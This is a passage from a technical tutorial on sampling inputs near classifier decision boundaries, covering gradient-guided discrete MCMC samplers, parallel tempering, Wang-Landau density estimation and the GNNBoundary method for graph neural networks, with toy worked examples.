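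The standard check for a stuck walk is to run several from very different starting points. In the toy example, a walk that starts with no loops and one that starts with four should both settle at the 40:60 split. With the target of 0.731 and σ = 0.02, walks from different starts would get stuck on different programs, which would reveal the problem. When Zhou and colleagues found that one robot controller nearly always passed obstacles on the left, they restarted the sampler many times to make sure that the pattern wasn't an accident of one walk. Even when the walks agree, they may all have missed the same region. Booth and colleagues call deciding when to stop an open problem, and they chose their stopping points partly by how much computation was needed.

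A prior can also be so strong that it largely determines the samples. Suppose the toy grammar chooses "loop" only 1% of the time. With σ = 0.1, about 97% of the samples have one loop and 1.5% have two, so very few samples fall on one side of the boundary. With σ = 0.3, 91% of the samples have no loops, and their score is 0.047. Language models make this problem worse because their probabilities multiply over many tokens. With a target of 0.5 and σ = 0.1, raising the score from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the weight by about 270,000, but ten tokens that are each four times less likely divide it by about a million. A narrower tolerance gives the score more influence, but it may freeze the walk.

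If the prior is too weak, the samples are gibberish. Liu and colleagues inspected hundreds of sampled images, including many with the same logits as real digits, and didn't find one recognisable digit. Images with higher logits more often had a black background, which suggests that the network relies on the background to tell 1s from 0s. But such samples are little help in understanding how the network treats real digits.

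The best way to avoid mistaking the prior's influence for the classifier's is to draw a second set of inputs from the prior alone. If 90% of the sampled programs contain a loop, we learn something about the classifier only if the share in the second set is different. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* describes 60 sampled programs that model a series of passenger numbers. A linear trend appears in 95% of them and a sudden change of pattern in 22%. From the paper's rule probabilities, we can calculate that about 29% of programs drawn from the grammar alone would include a linear trend and about 6% a sudden change. The data therefore made both features more than three times as common. Without this comparison, we might dismiss the sudden change because it appears in so few of the sampled programs.

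## Using gradients to propose discrete edits

The samplers described so far propose edits without considering their effect on the score, then reject the bad ones in the accept step. If only four statements in a 1,000-statement program affect the score, 99.6% of single-statement edits can't bring it closer to the target. We could classify every neighbour first and favour the useful edits, but that takes one run of the network per neighbour at every step. A gradient roughly estimates how each edit would change the score, using a single extra pass through the network.

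### What a gradient means at a discrete input

A program either contains a loop or doesn't, so it isn't obvious that its score has a gradient at all. It has one because the network does its arithmetic on real numbers. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, point out that many functions of discrete inputs are ordinary differentiable functions that people happen to evaluate only at discrete points. In the toy classifier, let xᵢ be 1 if statement i is a loop and 0 if it is a step. Then

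score(x) = sigmoid(2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − 3)

and nothing stops us from putting in x₁ = 0.9. Similarly, a network that reads code first replaces each token with an embedding, and it can process embeddings that belong to no token.

Let f(x) be the logarithm of the weight that the sampler gives to x. For a target score t and a tolerance σ, with all inputs equally plausible, f(x) = −(score(x) − t)² / (2σ²). The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes as xᵢ starts to increase. A real edit moves xᵢ all the way from 0 to 1 or back, so we extend the slope in a straight line to estimate the change:

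dᵢ = (1 − 2xᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The first factor is +1 for turning a step into a loop and −1 for the reverse. One gradient gives the estimates for all positions.

Tokens work the same way. If gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i, then replacing token u with token v changes f by roughly gᵢ · (e_v − e_u), where e_u and e_v are the embeddings of u and v. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a text of 100 tokens has about 5 million single-token replacements, and one gradient is enough to estimate the effects of all of them.

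Take the toy classifier at three loops, with a target of 0.5 and σ = 0.1.

| Edit | Estimated change in f | Real change in f |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the three loops | +4.09 | +7.57 |
| Add a fourth loop | −4.09 | −1.93 |

Both estimates have the right sign but are wrong by a factor of about two. The score curve is flat at three loops and much steeper at two, so a straight line fits it poorly.

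### Gibbs-with-Gradients

Grathwohl and colleagues call their sampler Gibbs-with-Gradients, after Gibbs sampling, an older method that resamples one position at a time. It picks the position to edit with probability

q(i | x) = exp(dᵢ / 2) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ / 2)

which is the softmax function applied to half of each estimate. It makes the edit, computes the gradient again at the new input x′, and accepts with probability

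min(1, exp(f(x′) − f(x)) × q(i | x′) / q(i | x))

The second factor is the Hastings correction. Because the accept step uses the actual values of f, bad estimates can't bias the samples in the long run, but they can make sampling much slower.

The reason for halving the estimates appears if we suppose that they are exact and divide them by some number τ instead of 2. The ratio in the accept step then becomes

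exp((1 − 2/τ)(f(x′) − f(x))) × Z(x) / Z(x′)

where Z(x) is the sum in the denominator of q. With τ = 1, the sampler goes greedily for the best edit, but the first factor shrinks as the edit gets better, so it tends to reject the very moves it favours. With a huge τ, it picks edits almost at random. With τ = 2, the first factor is exactly 1. That leaves Z(x)/Z(x′), which is usually close to 1 because f tends to vary in a similar way around neighbouring inputs. Zanella (2020), whose work Grathwohl and colleagues build on, proved that this choice belongs to the most efficient class of proposals that use local changes in f.

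In the toy example, the sampler picks a loop for removal with probability 0.994, compared with 0.75 for a random choice, but it accepts the removal only a third of the time.

| Way of choosing the edit | Picks a loop to remove | Accepts the removal | Moves to two loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.750 | 1.00 | 0.750 |
| By gradient | 0.994 | 0.33 | 0.330 |
| By the exact changes in f | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

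The problem comes from the gradient at two loops, which predicts that removing another loop would raise f by 9.09. The real change is 0, because one loop and two loops score equally far from 0.5. Because of this error, the sampler would almost never propose going back from two loops to three, so the accept step rejects two-thirds of the useful moves from three loops to two.

So for a program this short, a random choice reaches the boundary faster. If the program has 996 more statements that don't affect the score, a random choice removes one of the three loops in 0.3% of steps. The gradient sampler picks one of the loops in 2.3% of steps and always accepts the edit, so it is nearly eight times as fast per step. The advantage comes from skipping positions that don't affect the score, and long inputs usually have many of them.

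Grathwohl and colleagues prove that their sampler is at least c times as efficient per step as one that uses the exact changes, with

c = exp(−L D² / 2)

where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change and D is the length of the largest permitted edit. For one Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each tend to match their neighbours, c is 0.67 however large the grid. For the toy classifier it is below 10⁻²⁰, which guarantees nothing. L grows as 1/σ², so a narrow tolerance makes the gradient less trustworthy as well as making the walk more likely to freeze.

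The method has worked much better on large problems than this bound suggests. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained deep networks to model black-and-white images, each training step needed 40 steps of their gradient-based sampler or 800 of ordinary Gibbs sampling, and training ran 9.5 times faster with gradients. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, one Gibbs step needs 256 runs of the network, while one gradient step needs two. However, these networks modeled which images are likely, and a narrow score band around a classifier's boundary is harder to sample from, for the reason just given.

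### Changing many positions at once

In *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022) adapt the Langevin algorithm, which on continuous inputs takes a step along the gradient and adds Gaussian noise. Their discrete Langevin proposal keeps the same bell curve but gives probability only to valid inputs. The formula then splits into a separate choice for each position. Where a position holds 0 or 1, the probability of flipping it is

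sigmoid(dᵢ / 2 − 1 / (2α))

The step size α controls how many positions change. The sampler uses one gradient to make an independent choice at each position, then accepts or rejects all the changes together.

On a 25-spin Ising model, the proposal changed six spins per step on average, and 52% of proposals were accepted. A version of Gibbs-with-Gradients that changes up to six spins had 43% of its proposals accepted and used about six times as much computation.

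Changing several positions together helps most when they depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues masked a quarter of the words in 20 sentences and sampled replacements using the language model BERT. One sentence mentioned a baseball player and six opening-day games, with blanks for how many of the games and what the player did. Gibbs sampling returned "all of which he started" in four of its five answers. The Langevin sampler gave five different answers, including that he led three of the games and that he missed six. Code has similar dependencies. If a variable's declaration and its use must change together, a sampler that changes one token at a time has to pass through a broken program.

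The estimate for changing several positions at once is the sum of their separate estimates, which makes large steps unreliable. For a program with three loops in the toy classifier, the estimated change from removing all three is 3 × 4.09, or about +12.3. The real change is 0, because the programs with three loops and no loops score equally far from 0.5, on opposite sides. With α = 0.5, the sampler removes each loop with probability 0.74, so it proposes removing all three 40% of the time. With α = 0.2, this falls to 6%.

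We could drop the accept step to save computation. Zhang and colleagues show that for some simple distributions the resulting bias vanishes as α shrinks. But Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, prove for a version of the same sampler that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially as α shrinks, so keeping the accept step is safer.

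### Getting out of one mode

A mode is a group of high-weight inputs surrounded by low-weight ones. Gradients lead a walk into the nearest mode and give it no information about the others. Much of the work on these samplers in 2025 and 2026 addresses this problem.

Liang and colleagues use parallel tempering, an older technique that runs several copies of the walk at once. Copy k multiplies f by a number βₖ between 0 and 1. The copy with β = 1 samples the distribution we want, and the copies with smaller β sample flatter versions of it, so they move more freely. Neighbouring copies sometimes swap their current inputs, and a swap is more likely if it gives the better input to the copy with the larger β.

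For a target score with a uniform prior, multiplying f by β is the same as widening the tolerance from σ to σ/√β. With a target of 0.731 and σ = 0.02, the toy classifier's walk effectively never left its first two-loop program. A second copy with β = 0.04 has an effective σ of 0.1, so it leaves about once in 23 steps. Once it reaches another two-loop program, a swap moves that program to the first copy.

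The gain from tempering varied in Liang and colleagues' experiments. On a grid with 16 separate peaks, the error was 0.019 with tempering, 0.029 with the best alternative and 0.077 with the plain Langevin sampler. With peaks of a different shape, tempering barely beat the best alternative (0.0213 against 0.0218). On five models trained on images, tempering was clearly better on one and about the same on the others. Each extra copy also adds computation.

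Mohanty and Zhang (2026), in *Slithering Through Gaps*, object that tempering can't cross a gap where the probability is exactly 0, since 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. A prior that rules out invalid code creates such gaps throughout the space of programs. A copy with β = 0, which Liang and colleagues include, could cross them if we also removed the prior from its target distribution, but it would then mostly sample invalid programs.

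Mohanty and Zhang's sampler jumps over the gaps instead. It adds random noise to every position, converts the noisy numbers back to valid values at random, favouring the nearest ones, and accepts or rejects the result. Gradient steps then refine the input. In the frozen toy example, one jump can turn a loop into a step and a step into a loop, producing another two-loop program. When searching for the shortest route through 14 cities, the sampler's routes averaged 278 in length, compared with 337 for parallel tempering and 339 for the plain Langevin sampler.

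The noise does not depend on which jumps are worthwhile, and even after tuning, the sampler accepted only 13–14% of them. The rate would probably be far lower for programs, because at the compilation rates that Petke and colleagues measured for random statement edits, only about 8% of five-edit jumps would compile. Where we know which combined edits are useful, such as swapping two statements, it is simpler to add them to the permitted edits.

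Two other recent samplers change the gradient's direction. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) adjusts the gradient according to the walk's history, and works with both Gibbs-with-Gradients and the discrete Langevin proposal. *Entropy-Guided Sampling of Flat Modes in Discrete Spaces* (2025) steers the walk towards high-weight inputs surrounded by other high-weight inputs. That could help in finding inputs that keep a high score after small edits, but it is poorly suited to finding boundary pairs, where one edit changes the label.

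### Counting the inputs at every score

A sampler with a target score produces examples but doesn't show how common they are. Liu and colleagues' gradient Wang-Landau sampler estimates how many inputs receive each logit value. It produced gibberish images when every image counted as equally plausible.

The sampler divides the logits into narrow bins and keeps two histograms. The first, S, is a running estimate of the logarithm of the number of inputs in each bin. The second, H, counts visits. Both start at 0. The walk gives an input with logit z the weight

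weight(x) = exp(−S(z(x)))

so inputs in bins that seem crowded get low weights. After each step, the sampler adds a fixed amount to S in the current bin and 1 to H. The longer the walk stays in a bin, the lower that bin's weight becomes, until the walk moves on.

When all the bins have had roughly equal numbers of visits, the sampler halves the amount it adds to S, resets H to 0 and starts another round, in which the smaller additions refine the estimate. Liu and colleagues count H as flat if its largest and smallest entries differ by less than the average entry. This is a loose test, since bins with 60 and 140 visits can pass when the average is 100.

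For the toy classifier, the five logits should end up with values of S that correspond to 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 programs. A two-loop program then has a sixth of the weight of the program with no loops, and the walk spends a fifth of its time at each logit. The method finds only the ratios between the counts, but since there are 16 programs in total, we can work out the counts and see that 11 programs score above 0.5.

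Liu and colleagues use Gibbs-with-Gradients proposals with f = −S. Since S is a histogram, they interpolate between its bins to get a slope, which they multiply by the gradient of the logit. Using the logit avoids the flat ends of the sigmoid. The direction of the proposals changes during the run because f is higher in the bins that seem less crowded so far.

They checked the sampler on a network that distinguishes 0s from 1s in 5 by 5 images of black or white pixels. There are only 2²⁵ such images, about 34 million, so they could run the network on every one. The sampler's histogram matched the full count almost exactly. This is good evidence that the method works on small inputs, but it doesn't validate the estimates for full-sized digits, which hadn't converged.

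The full-sized results still show what kinds of image receive each logit. Real digits had logits between −20 and 12. Most possible images had logits near −55, so the network classifies typical noise as a 0 more confidently than it classifies any real 0. Liu and colleagues drew 200 images from each group of five logits, and even in the range of real digits, none of the samples was a recognisable digit. If the 200 images in a group were independent, recognisable digits probably make up less than 1.5% of that group.

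A larger network, with 100% accuracy on the test digits, gave unrecognisable images logits as low as −220, although that run was far from finished. This doesn't necessarily make either network a bad classifier of digits, because both were trained to separate 0s from 1s and never trained on noise. But the counts show that a logit typical of real digits is no evidence that an image is a digit.

### From all inputs to plausible ones

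Liu, Li and colleagues, the same group, later added human judgement to the counts in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023). They sample inputs from each bin, ask people to rate them from 0 to 1, and average the ratings, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. This estimates how often people would agree with the network across the whole input space. The weighting makes a large difference. If all 1,000 inputs in one bin are good, but only 1% of the million inputs in another are, the overall figure is 1.1%.

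They applied this to a classifier of film reviews that was 91% accurate on ordinary test sentences. The sampled inputs with a logit of 7, meaning confidently positive, were lists of unrelated words with some praise mixed in. All eight ten-token examples they print contain at least one clearly positive word, such as "refreshing", "beautifully" or "inspiring". They conclude that the classifier relies mainly on keywords and little on grammar. Four of the five longer examples begin with the same three words, probably because the walk had changed little at those positions, so the five are weaker evidence than five independent samples would be.

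For language models, they count only texts whose likelihood under the model falls in a middle range, because very likely texts turned out to be repetitive and very unlikely ones were hard to understand. They also replace the Wang-Landau sampler with parallel tempering followed by reweighting, which divides the number of visits to each input by the weight that the sampler gave it. On the toy classifier, a walk that uses the score as the weight visits the program with four loops 21 times as often as the one with none, and dividing the visits by the scores makes the two equal. On the 10⁸ sequences of eight digits, their results were very close to a full count.

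*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these counts to compare two language models. It samples likely texts from each model, evaluates them with the other model, and counts how many texts fall at each size of disagreement. It then uses the texts that are likely under both models to put the two sets of counts on the same scale. Suppose this shared group contains 10 of 50 texts sampled from model A and 25 of 50 from model B. The group is then a fifth of A's likely texts and half of B's, so A must have 2.5 times as many likely texts as B. The same approach could find programs on which two versions of a malware detector disagree, by counting the programs at each difference between the two versions' logits.

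### Where gradients stop helping

The gradient depends on how the function behaves between valid inputs, which may be unrelated to its values at the valid inputs. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one variable θ that is either −1 or 1, and f(θ) = 2ε sin(πθ/2). The two values of f differ by 4ε, but the slope is 0 at both points, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect of flipping θ is 0. A classifier trained only on real tokens was not trained on points between their embeddings, and its slopes there may be misleading in the same way.

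Insertions and deletions have no gradient. Both Gibbs-with-Gradients and the discrete Langevin proposal assume a fixed number of positions, each with a fixed list of options. For the film reviews, Liu and colleagues fixed the length at 66 tokens and padded shorter sentences at the end. Replacing a padding token then lengthens the text, but only at the end. Inserting a statement at the top of a program still shifts everything after it. A sampler can instead alternate gradient-guided replacements with random insertions and deletions, as long as each kind of move has its own Hastings correction.

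The estimates also don't account for syntax, so the replacement with the highest estimate may well be a bracket that stops the program from compiling. We can restrict the softmax to permitted edits, as long as we apply the same restriction when computing the reverse probability. For an edit that changes several tokens, such as renaming a variable, we can add up the estimates for each occurrence of the name, but this carries the same risk of error as removing three loops at once. If the network's input is a feature vector, the gradient covers changes to the features but not the side effects of the code needed to produce those changes.

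Many classifiers provide no useful gradient. An online service may return only a label or a score, and a random forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. If we have access to scores and there are few enough neighbours, we can classify them all to compute the exact change in score from each edit. We can also train a substitute network to imitate the classifier and use the substitute's gradients. The accept step uses the real classifier's score, so a poor substitute would slow the sampler down without changing the distribution it eventually samples from.

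## Generating boundary graphs through a continuous relaxation

Samplers guided by gradients visit only valid inputs, but a search can also pass through invalid ones. A continuous relaxation replaces each yes-or-no choice in a graph with a number between 0 and 1. We can then follow gradients as we would with an image and turn the numbers back into edges at the end. Wang and Shen (2024) used this approach in *GNNBoundary* to generate graphs near the decision boundaries of graph neural networks.

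A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers. Each layer updates a node's list using messages from the nodes that share an edge with that node. A pooling layer combines the nodes' lists into one, the embedding of the whole graph. The remaining layers turn this embedding into one logit per class.

### One edge as a number

Suppose an edge should be present with probability θ. We store a parameter ω that can be any real number and set θ = sigmoid(ω). To decide whether the edge is present, we draw a random number ε between 0 and 1 and add the edge if

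ω + log(ε / (1 − ε)) > 0

This happens with probability θ. But the result jumps from "no edge" to "edge", so its gradient with respect to ω is 0 almost everywhere. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace jumps of this kind with a smooth curve. For a single edge, their trick gives

ã = sigmoid((ω + log(ε / (1 − ε))) / τ)

The number ã is the relaxed edge. All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on ω, so we can hold ε fixed and compute how the network's output changes with ω. The temperature τ controls how close ã usually is to 0 or 1. For an edge with θ = 0.6, two draws of ε give these values:

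| ε | Ordinary edge | Relaxed edge, τ = 1 | Relaxed edge, τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Absent | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | Present | 0.78 | 1.00 |

To run the network on such a graph, we let every pair of nodes exchange messages and multiply each message by the value of the edge between them, such as 0.39. For choices with more than two options, such as the type of a node, we similarly add Gumbel noise to each option's log probability, divide by τ and apply a softmax.

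A low temperature gives nearly valid graphs but makes the gradients erratic. The slope of ã with respect to ω is ã(1 − ã)/τ. At τ = 1, the two draws in the table have slopes of 0.24 and 0.17. At τ = 0.15, the slopes are 0.32 and 0.002, so the second draw has almost no influence on ω. Jang and colleagues therefore start at a high temperature and lower it during training. Wang and Shen use τ = 0.15.

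After the optimization, we can keep every edge whose θ is above 0.5, or include each edge at random with probability θ. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022), an earlier method for generating graphs with extreme scores, does the latter.

### Which classes share a boundary

With three or more classes, the regions of two classes may not meet, in which case there is no boundary graph between them. Wang and Shen use the last hidden layer to look for classes that do meet. The network computes each logit as a weighted sum of that layer's outputs, so every logit changes at a constant rate along a straight line between two embeddings.

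Two classes count as adjacent if more than 80% of 10,000 pairs of graphs, with one graph from each class, pass a test. A pair passes if no third class has the highest logit anywhere on the line between the two graphs' embeddings.

Because the logits change at constant rates along the line, it's enough to check whether a third class has the highest logit at the point where the two classes tie. Suppose the logits for classes A, B and C are 4, 0 and 1 at one end of the line and 0, 4 and 2 at the other. A and B tie at the midpoint with logits of 2, where C's logit is 1.5, so C never has the highest logit. If C's logits at the two ends were 2 and 3, its logit at the midpoint would be 2.5, and the pair would fail because C would beat both A and B there.

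Wang and Shen ran the test on three classifiers, one for each of the datasets Motif, Collab and Enzymes. Motif contains artificial graphs with one of four patterns: a house (House), a house with extra edges (House-X), four nodes all joined to each other (Complete-4), or five nodes all joined to each other (Complete-5). Collab contains the collaboration networks of physicists in three fields, and Enzymes contains enzyme molecules of six types.

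| Classifier | Training graphs | Test graphs | Test accuracy | Adjacent pairs of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 10,378 | 1,153 | 99% | 3 of 6 |
| Collab | 4,500 | 500 | 74% | 2 of 3 |
| Enzymes | 540 | 60 | 52% | 6 of 15 |

House and Complete-5 weren't adjacent, which makes sense because Complete-5 has many more edges. *[RE] GNNBoundary* (Bertrand, Bierling and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments, added two datasets, and confirmed that the test reliably identifies adjacent classes.

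The test can pass when no boundary graph exists, because the embedding at the tie may not belong to any graph. It can also fail when one does exist, if the two regions meet in a place that few of the sampled lines cross. The result also depends on the lines' endpoints. Wang and Shen took theirs from GNNInterpreter so that the method wouldn't need the training data, and lines between real graphs might give different percentages.

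### A loss that leaves the leading class alone

To generate a boundary graph for two classes, we need a loss that is low when both score 0.5. The obvious choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −0.5 log p₁ − 0.5 log p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the scores of the two target classes. The derivative of this loss with respect to a class's logit is p − 0.5 for a target class and p for any other class, where p is that class's score. Gradient descent therefore lowers a target class's logit whenever that class scores above 0.5.

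Wang and Shen object that a boundary graph should resemble both classes, so the search shouldn't remove evidence for either. In their replacement loss, each non-target class gets a downward push of βp², where β is a constant. A target class gets an upward push of α(1 − p)², where α is another constant, unless it already has the highest score of all the classes. In that case it gets no push. With α = β = 1, the two losses push the logits of a three-class network as follows:

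| Class | Score | Push from cross-entropy | Push from the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Second target | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.81 |
| Other class | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |

The first target's score still falls under the replacement loss, but only because the second target catches up.

Cross-entropy can also reach a tie, so the objection to it concerns what the graph contains. Scores depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 0, 0 and −5 give the same scores as logits of 6, 6 and 1. But a graph with the first set of logits may contain little evidence for either target, while a graph with the second set probably contains features of both. The replacement loss favours the second kind of graph but doesn't guarantee it, because one edge can affect several logits, and an edit that raises one target's logit may lower the other's.

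### Keeping the graph small and deciding when to stop

Each step of GNNBoundary draws 32 relaxed graphs, averages their losses, and adjusts the parameters of the edges and nodes by gradient descent. Since large graphs are hard to read, the loss also includes a size penalty:

penalty = softplus(sum of all θ − B)²

The sum is the expected number of edges, and B is the most edges we want. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of "x if positive, otherwise 0". With B = 10, a graph with 12 expected edges has a penalty of 4.5, and one with 6 expected edges has almost no penalty.

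A strong size penalty can stop the search from reaching the boundary, so GNNBoundary varies the penalty's weight. The weight grows while both target scores are between 0.45 and 0.55 and shrinks back towards its starting value otherwise. The search therefore brings the two scores close together first and then makes the graph smaller. It stops when both scores are in that range and the graph is smaller than B.

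Another penalty keeps the parameters ω from growing so large that their gradients vanish. It also pulls each θ towards 0.5, where it's least clear whether the final graph should have the corresponding edge.

### How often the search succeeds

Wang and Shen generated 500 graphs for each of the 11 adjacent pairs. The mean scores of the target classes ranged from 0.466 to 0.526, with standard deviations of 0.013 to 0.028. The stopping rule accepts only graphs with both scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Scores spread evenly over that range would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.029.

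For comparison, a baseline joined a random graph from each class with a random edge. The joined graphs had average scores of 0.04 for House and 0.95 for House-X. This baseline is easy to beat because it does not optimize for equal scores.

The success rate is more informative. Wang and Shen ran the search 1,000 times per pair with each loss and counted the runs that reached the band within 500 steps. Five of the 11 pairs show the range:

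| Pair of classes | Replacement loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| House and Complete-4 | 100% | 100% |
| House and House-X | 86% | 80% |
| House-X and Complete-5 | 76% | 55% |
| Enzyme types 1 and 6 | 75% | 25% |
| Enzyme types 4 and 5 | 57% | 43% |

The replacement loss averaged a success rate of 84% over all 11 pairs, compared with 72% for cross-entropy. Enzyme types 1 and 6 account for much of this gap. Without them, the averages are 85% and 77%. The replacement loss was at least as successful as cross-entropy on every pair, and its successful runs usually needed fewer steps, though cross-entropy needed fewer for two pairs.

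The hardest pairs belong to the classifier that was right on only 52% of its test graphs, or about 31 of 60. That is well above the 17% expected from guessing among six equally common types. The classifier's boundary graphs are still evidence of how it behaves, but they are poor evidence of how the enzymes differ.

Both replications found the search harder to use than these success rates suggest. Bertrand and colleagues confirmed that GNNBoundary outperforms cross-entropy, but had to tune its settings intensively to make it converge. Chatupanyachotikul, Horns and Nastase (2025), in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, also found it highly sensitive to its settings. It reliably generated graphs near the boundary in some cases and failed to converge in others. A failed search on a new classifier is therefore only weak evidence that no boundary graph exists.

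Chatupanyachotikul and colleagues also found that the generated graphs lacked diversity and often came from a single region of the boundary. A success rate can't reveal this problem, since 500 near-copies of one graph would count as 500 successes. GNNBoundary also lacks an acceptance step like an MCMC sampler's, so the frequency of a kind of graph in its output doesn't show how common that kind is on the boundary.

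For the Motif classifier, we can compare the boundary graphs with the patterns that define the classes. Wang and Shen's graph between House and House-X has four purple nodes, and the one between House and Complete-4 has one. We'd expect more in the first, since both house patterns contain a purple node and Complete-4 doesn't. But neither house pattern has four. Wang and Shen acknowledge that the boundary graphs don't fully match what a person would expect, and suggest that the network's rules differ from ours. Because they show only one graph per pair of classes, we can't tell whether the number of purple nodes matters or varies from run to run.

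### Margin, thickness and complexity

Wang and Shen use the generated graphs to measure three properties of a boundary. Margin is the smallest distance from any sampled graph of a class to any boundary graph. Thickness measures how far the network's uncertainty extends from the boundary. It is calculated on the straight line from a graph of the class to a boundary graph:

thickness = average of (length of the line × share of the line where p₁ − p₂ < 0.75)

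If the line has length 10 and the class leads by less than 0.75 over the last 30% of it, that line contributes 3.

Both definitions need distances and straight lines. Graphs have no straight line between them, and graph edit distance is hard to compute, so Wang and Shen measure both properties on the embeddings from the pooling layer. They cite as a precedent *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which describes a decision region by a set of flat boundaries that together enclose it.

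Margins and thicknesses measured in embedding space depend on the embedding's scale. If we double every number in the pooling layer's output and halve the next layer's weights on those numbers, the network gives every graph the same score as before, but every margin and thickness doubles. We therefore can't use these values to work out how many edges we'd have to change or to compare two networks.

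Comparisons within one network make more sense. In the Collab network, high-energy physics had a smaller margin to its boundary with astrophysics than to its boundary with condensed matter. The network also misclassified high-energy graphs as astrophysics more often than as condensed matter. Wang and Shen report similar agreement for one comparison in each of the other networks. But with only three comparisons, all three would agree one time in eight even if margin were unrelated to errors.

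The margin also depends on which graphs we sample. A class's region extends up to its boundary, so the smallest distance over all graphs in the region could be close to zero. Wang and Shen get larger values because they measure from graphs that GNNInterpreter generated to score highly. Sampling more graphs can only reduce the margin or leave it unchanged.

Complexity describes how the boundary graphs' embeddings spread out in the last hidden layer. If that layer has D numbers, we compute the variance of the embeddings along each of D perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) and divide each variance by the total to get shares q₁, ..., q_D. Then

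complexity = −(q₁ log q₁ + ... + q_D log q_D) / log D

The result is 0 if all the variation is in one direction and 1 if it is equal in all directions. It ranged from 0.00000007 for House and House-X to 0.23 for enzyme types 2 and 3. Wang and Shen interpret this as a sign that the enzyme network has the most complicated boundaries.

However, complexity measures how varied the generated graphs are, not how much the boundary between two classes bends in the last hidden layer, because the boundary is flat there in all three networks. If the search keeps returning graphs from one region, as Chatupanyachotikul and colleagues observed, the boundary will seem simple however large it is. A value as low as 0.00000007 means the 500 graphs differed along essentially one direction. House and Complete-4 had the same value to three significant figures, which may be an artefact of the computer's arithmetic.

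Bertrand and colleagues recalculated the three properties and got results that differed widely from the published ones. They concluded that the statistics are neither reliable nor precise. We'd expect this if the values depend heavily on which graphs a particular run happens to find.

### What rounding does to the score

GNNBoundary's stopping rule scores the expected graph, in which each edge's value is its probability θ, usually a fraction. Wang and Shen don't state whether they round this graph before checking its score, or whether the reported mean scores belong to rounded graphs. This matters because rounding edge values to 0 or 1 can break a tie between two classes.

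Take a graph with three nodes and three possible edges, a, b and c, and a classifier that detects triangles:

score = sigmoid(8abc − 4)

If all three edges have the value 0.794, their product is 0.5 and the score is 0.5, so the relaxed search has succeeded. Rounding sets all three edges to 1, and the resulting triangle scores 0.982. If we draw each edge with probability 0.794, we get a triangle half the time and a graph that scores 0.018 the rest of the time. The average score is still 0.5, but no real graph scores close to 0.5.

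The rounded triangle is at least on the boundary by the neighbour definition, because removing any edge changes its label. Rounding can also lead away from the boundary. In the toy classifier, we can relax each statement to 0.375 of a loop, which makes 1.5 loops in total and a score of 0.5. Every statement then rounds to "step", which gives a program with no loops. That program scores 0.047, and all its neighbours have the same label as it does. Relaxed values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 also add up to 1.5 loops, but they round to a program with one or two loops, and all such programs are on the boundary. Both relaxed programs score 0.5, so we can't tell from the score whether rounding will give a program on the boundary.

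A low temperature doesn't prevent this. At τ = 0.15, about 79% of the relaxed samples for an edge with θ = 0.6 are below 0.05 or above 0.95. But some are near 0 and others near 1, and the edge's value in the expected graph is still 0.6. The 32 sampled graphs used to compute the loss can therefore be nearly valid while the expected graph, which is used to decide when to stop, is not.

Small rounding errors can also add up. Suppose ten edges each have the value 0.9 and each full edge raises the logit by 0.5. Rounding all ten up to 1 raises the logit by 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which moves a score of 0.5 to 0.62, outside the band.

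The simplest safeguard is to round the relaxed graph first and then score the result with the original network. Jang and colleagues similarly trained on relaxed samples and evaluated on discrete ones. They also describe a "straight-through" variant, which rounds the sample before the network processes it and uses the relaxed version only to compute the gradient. The search would then score only valid graphs, but the gradient would no longer match the graph being scored. In four comparisons on handwritten digits, ordinary relaxation gave slightly to moderately better results than this variant, even though the evaluation used discrete samples. Those experiments trained networks to generate images, so they don't show which version is better for finding boundary graphs.

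When the rounded graph is outside the score band, the search may still be useful, because GNNBoundary learns a probability for every edge. We can draw a hundred graphs from these probabilities and score each one. If two of them have different labels, bisection along a path of edge flips between them finds a boundary pair. In the triangle example, two random draws have different labels half the time.

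These draws can be invalid graphs, because GNNBoundary treats every edge as independent. Suppose a valid graph needs two particular edges together or not at all. If each has probability 0.5, half of the draws contain exactly one of them and are invalid. Opening and closing brackets in a program would have the same problem. We could relax a token into a blend of "less than" and "less than or equal", but we'd still have to compile the rounded program and score it again before calling it a boundary input.

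## Finding inputs that receive extreme scores

To find an input with a high score, we edit an input repeatedly and keep each edit that raises the score. To find scores near 0, we keep the edits that lower it instead. This is simpler than searching for boundary inputs, where an edit can push the score past the boundary and the search then has to reverse direction.

Climbing on the logit works better than climbing on the score, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. Suppose we lengthen the toy classifier's programs to 40 statements and keep the logit at 2a − 3. About 99.9% of the 2⁴⁰ possible programs, more than a trillion, have at least 11 loops. Their logits are 19 or more, so their scores all round to exactly 1. The logits still range from 19 to 77 and rise by 2 with each extra loop, so they always show which edit is better.

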